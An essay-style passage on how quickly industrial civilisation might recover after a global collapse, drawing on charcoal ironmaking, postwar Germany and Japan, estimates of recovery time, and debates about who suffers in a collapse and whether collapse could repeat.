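Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850. Smelting it all with charcoal would have required about 2.6 million hectares of woodland, more than a tenth of the country. The world now makes about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, which would require over a third of its forests. Charcoal could therefore support an industry the size of early Victorian Britain's in several regions at once, but not one close to the size of today's. Warm countries would do better because trees grow faster there. Brazil still makes several million tonnes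 of iron a year with eucalyptus charcoal.

A sentence in a book could spare survivors of a collapse years of experiment in steelmaking. In 1856 Henry Bessemer showed that blowing air through molten iron burns off the carbon and releases enough heat to keep the metal liquid, so turning the iron into steel takes little fuel. His method failed with the phosphorus-rich ores common in Europe, and more than twenty years passed before two cousins in Wales found that lining the vessel with a limestone-like rock removes the phosphorus.

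They would also need machine tools, which are normally made with other machine tools. Starting without any is easier than it sounds. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and many hobbyists have since copied him. A crude lathe can be used to make a better one. Tools built this way could make ploughs, though not an EUV machine.

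A society with good steel could make ammonia for fertiliser by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at around 200 times normal air pressure. The hydrogen can come from splitting water with electricity, and a Norwegian company was making ammonia this way with hydropower by the end of the 1920s. Each tonne of ammonia takes about 11 megawatt-hours of electricity. A dam supplying 100 megawatts all year could therefore produce about 80,000 tonnes, enough to fertilise 650,000 hectares with 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

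Depletion is much less of a worry for metals than for fuels. Miners have worked through the richest copper ores, but most of that copper is now in cables and pipes, in purer form than it was in the ground. Burned coal can't be recovered, but a lot of coal remains near the surface. Rodriguez notes that a single open-pit mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Such mines will eventually run out, which MacAskill counts as a further reason to leave coal in the ground.

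Manheim worries that people can't return to older methods once the tools and skills are gone. For steel, at least, this loss seems more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it permanently, because at each step survivors could use a method that has worked before. They would also need enough peace and food to spend years on the work.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan show how fast countries can rebuild when conditions are good. In 1946 West German industry produced about a third of what it had in 1936, and Japan's industrial output was similarly low. West Germany passed its 1936 level in 1950, and Japan passed its pre-war level about a year later.

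The Second World War did less damage to Germany and Japan than the ruins suggested. German firms had installed so much machinery during the war that, even after the bombing, West Germany had about a fifth more industrial capital in 1945 than in 1936. Japan had lost about a quarter of its physical wealth. Both countries were mainly short of food, transport, coal and usable money. Most of their engineers and skilled workers were alive and had been practising their trades until the surrender.

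After the Second World War, Japan's steelworks lacked coal and its coal mines lacked steel, a problem much like North Korea's in the 1990s. In 1947 the government sent most of the available coal to the steelworks and most of the steel back to the mines, and coal output rose by roughly 30 per cent in a year. Fuel oil from the United States helped to start the process. American food and loans supported both Japan and Germany, and foreign customers were soon buying Japanese trucks and German machines.

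Russia kept its factories in the 1990s but did not regain its earlier output until about 2007, while Germany and Japan lost many of theirs in the Second World War and recovered in about five years. Working institutions and trading partners therefore seem to matter more than intact factories. A worldwide collapse would remove the trading partners and could easily damage the institutions, so recovering as fast as Germany and Japan did is probably close to the best case.

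### How long recovery might take

For her extreme case, Rodriguez starts with 10,000 years, a rough guess at how long industry would take to appear after farming if history ran again. She then estimates how much the survivors' situation would shorten or lengthen that time.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
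| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined figure gives about 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was unlikely, the estimate rises to 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, but Rodriguez calls her estimate of their contribution very speculative. Without that contribution, the first range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rome is a reason for caution about the estimate, since the Church and much of Roman law survived in the West but living standards still took centuries to recover. But a society that kept its farms and much of its population would start far ahead of the one she describes.

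Rodriguez then asks whether people would recover before some natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wiped them out. Her answers fit a simple formula. If recovery takes T years on average and the yearly chance of extinction is h, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + hT).

With T at 30,000 years, the formula gives 97 per cent if h is 1 in 870,000 and 32 per cent if h is 1 in 14,000. Ord and two colleagues calculated both values of h as upper limits, based on how long humans have already survived. The lower value uses the much longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, so 97 per cent is the better-supported figure. But the formula assumes that people would always succeed if they had enough time, which the pessimists deny. Rodriguez herself now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult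 for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Who suffers in a collapse

Losing technology doesn't always make people worse off. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argues that we see past collapses from the viewpoint of the rich, who wrote the records and had the most to lose. In an Egyptian lament about the fall of the Old Kingdom, the writer complains that poor men now own beds and tombs. Most early states, in Kemp's view, lived by extracting grain and labour from their subjects, many of whom were better off without them. He also cites Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. Ten years later, infant mortality had fallen by 24 per cent and deaths in childbirth by 30 per cent, and on most measures Somalia had improved relative to its neighbours. However, school enrolment fell, and Somalis could still import medicines and telephones.

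Skeletal evidence partly supports Kemp on Rome. A chart in *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* shows that people in the western provinces were shortest under Roman rule and grew taller after about 400. Devereaux first used older data that showed the reverse, then added a correction. The researchers who produced the newer figures attribute the shorter heights under Rome to disease, which spread more easily through crowded towns and along trade routes. Devereaux suspects that the sample may also be skewed, because rich Romans often cremated their dead. If the newer figures are right, people after Rome had worse pots and houses but better health. Whether that was an improvement for them depends partly on whether they had been slaves.

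Kemp expects a modern collapse to be more harmful than past ones. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he says that elites fight to keep their power when states fall, and that they once used swords and muskets but now have nuclear weapons. He adds that people in the past could go back to farming or foraging, which most people today could not. This second point is hard to dispute, because about nine in ten Romans already worked the land, whereas more than half of humanity now lives in cities and even farmers depend on diesel and fertiliser. The danger from nuclear weapons depends on what causes the collapse. A solar storm that destroyed power grids need not lead to nuclear war, although a struggle over food might.

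### Collapse more than once

Recovery might not last either. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers seldom define recovery, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level needed to cause its own collapse. A society that has recovered in this sense may soon be in as much danger as the one that collapsed.

Nick Bostrom lists endless collapse and recovery among the possible futures of humanity, but doubts that the cycle could continue indefinitely. Every collapse would have to be bad enough to destroy industry without killing everyone, and every recovery would have to end before people developed a technology that made civilisation secure. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of dying out in each round and a 10 per cent chance of escaping the cycle for good. The chance that they are still in it after 20 rounds is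 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. With these numbers, they are as likely to escape as to die out. The odds would get worse if each civilisation burned the best of the remaining coal, and Rodriguez is much less confident that a society would recover after many collapses than after one.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and existential risk, thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or permanently prevent recovery, though he doesn't rule out either. In a comment on the video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. History gives some reason to worry, since Britain industrialised with slave-grown cotton and the Soviet Union did so partly with forced labour. Rulers in a hurry to rebuild might also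 use forced labour, and a society could rebuild its steelworks and power stations long before it restored elections or free speech.
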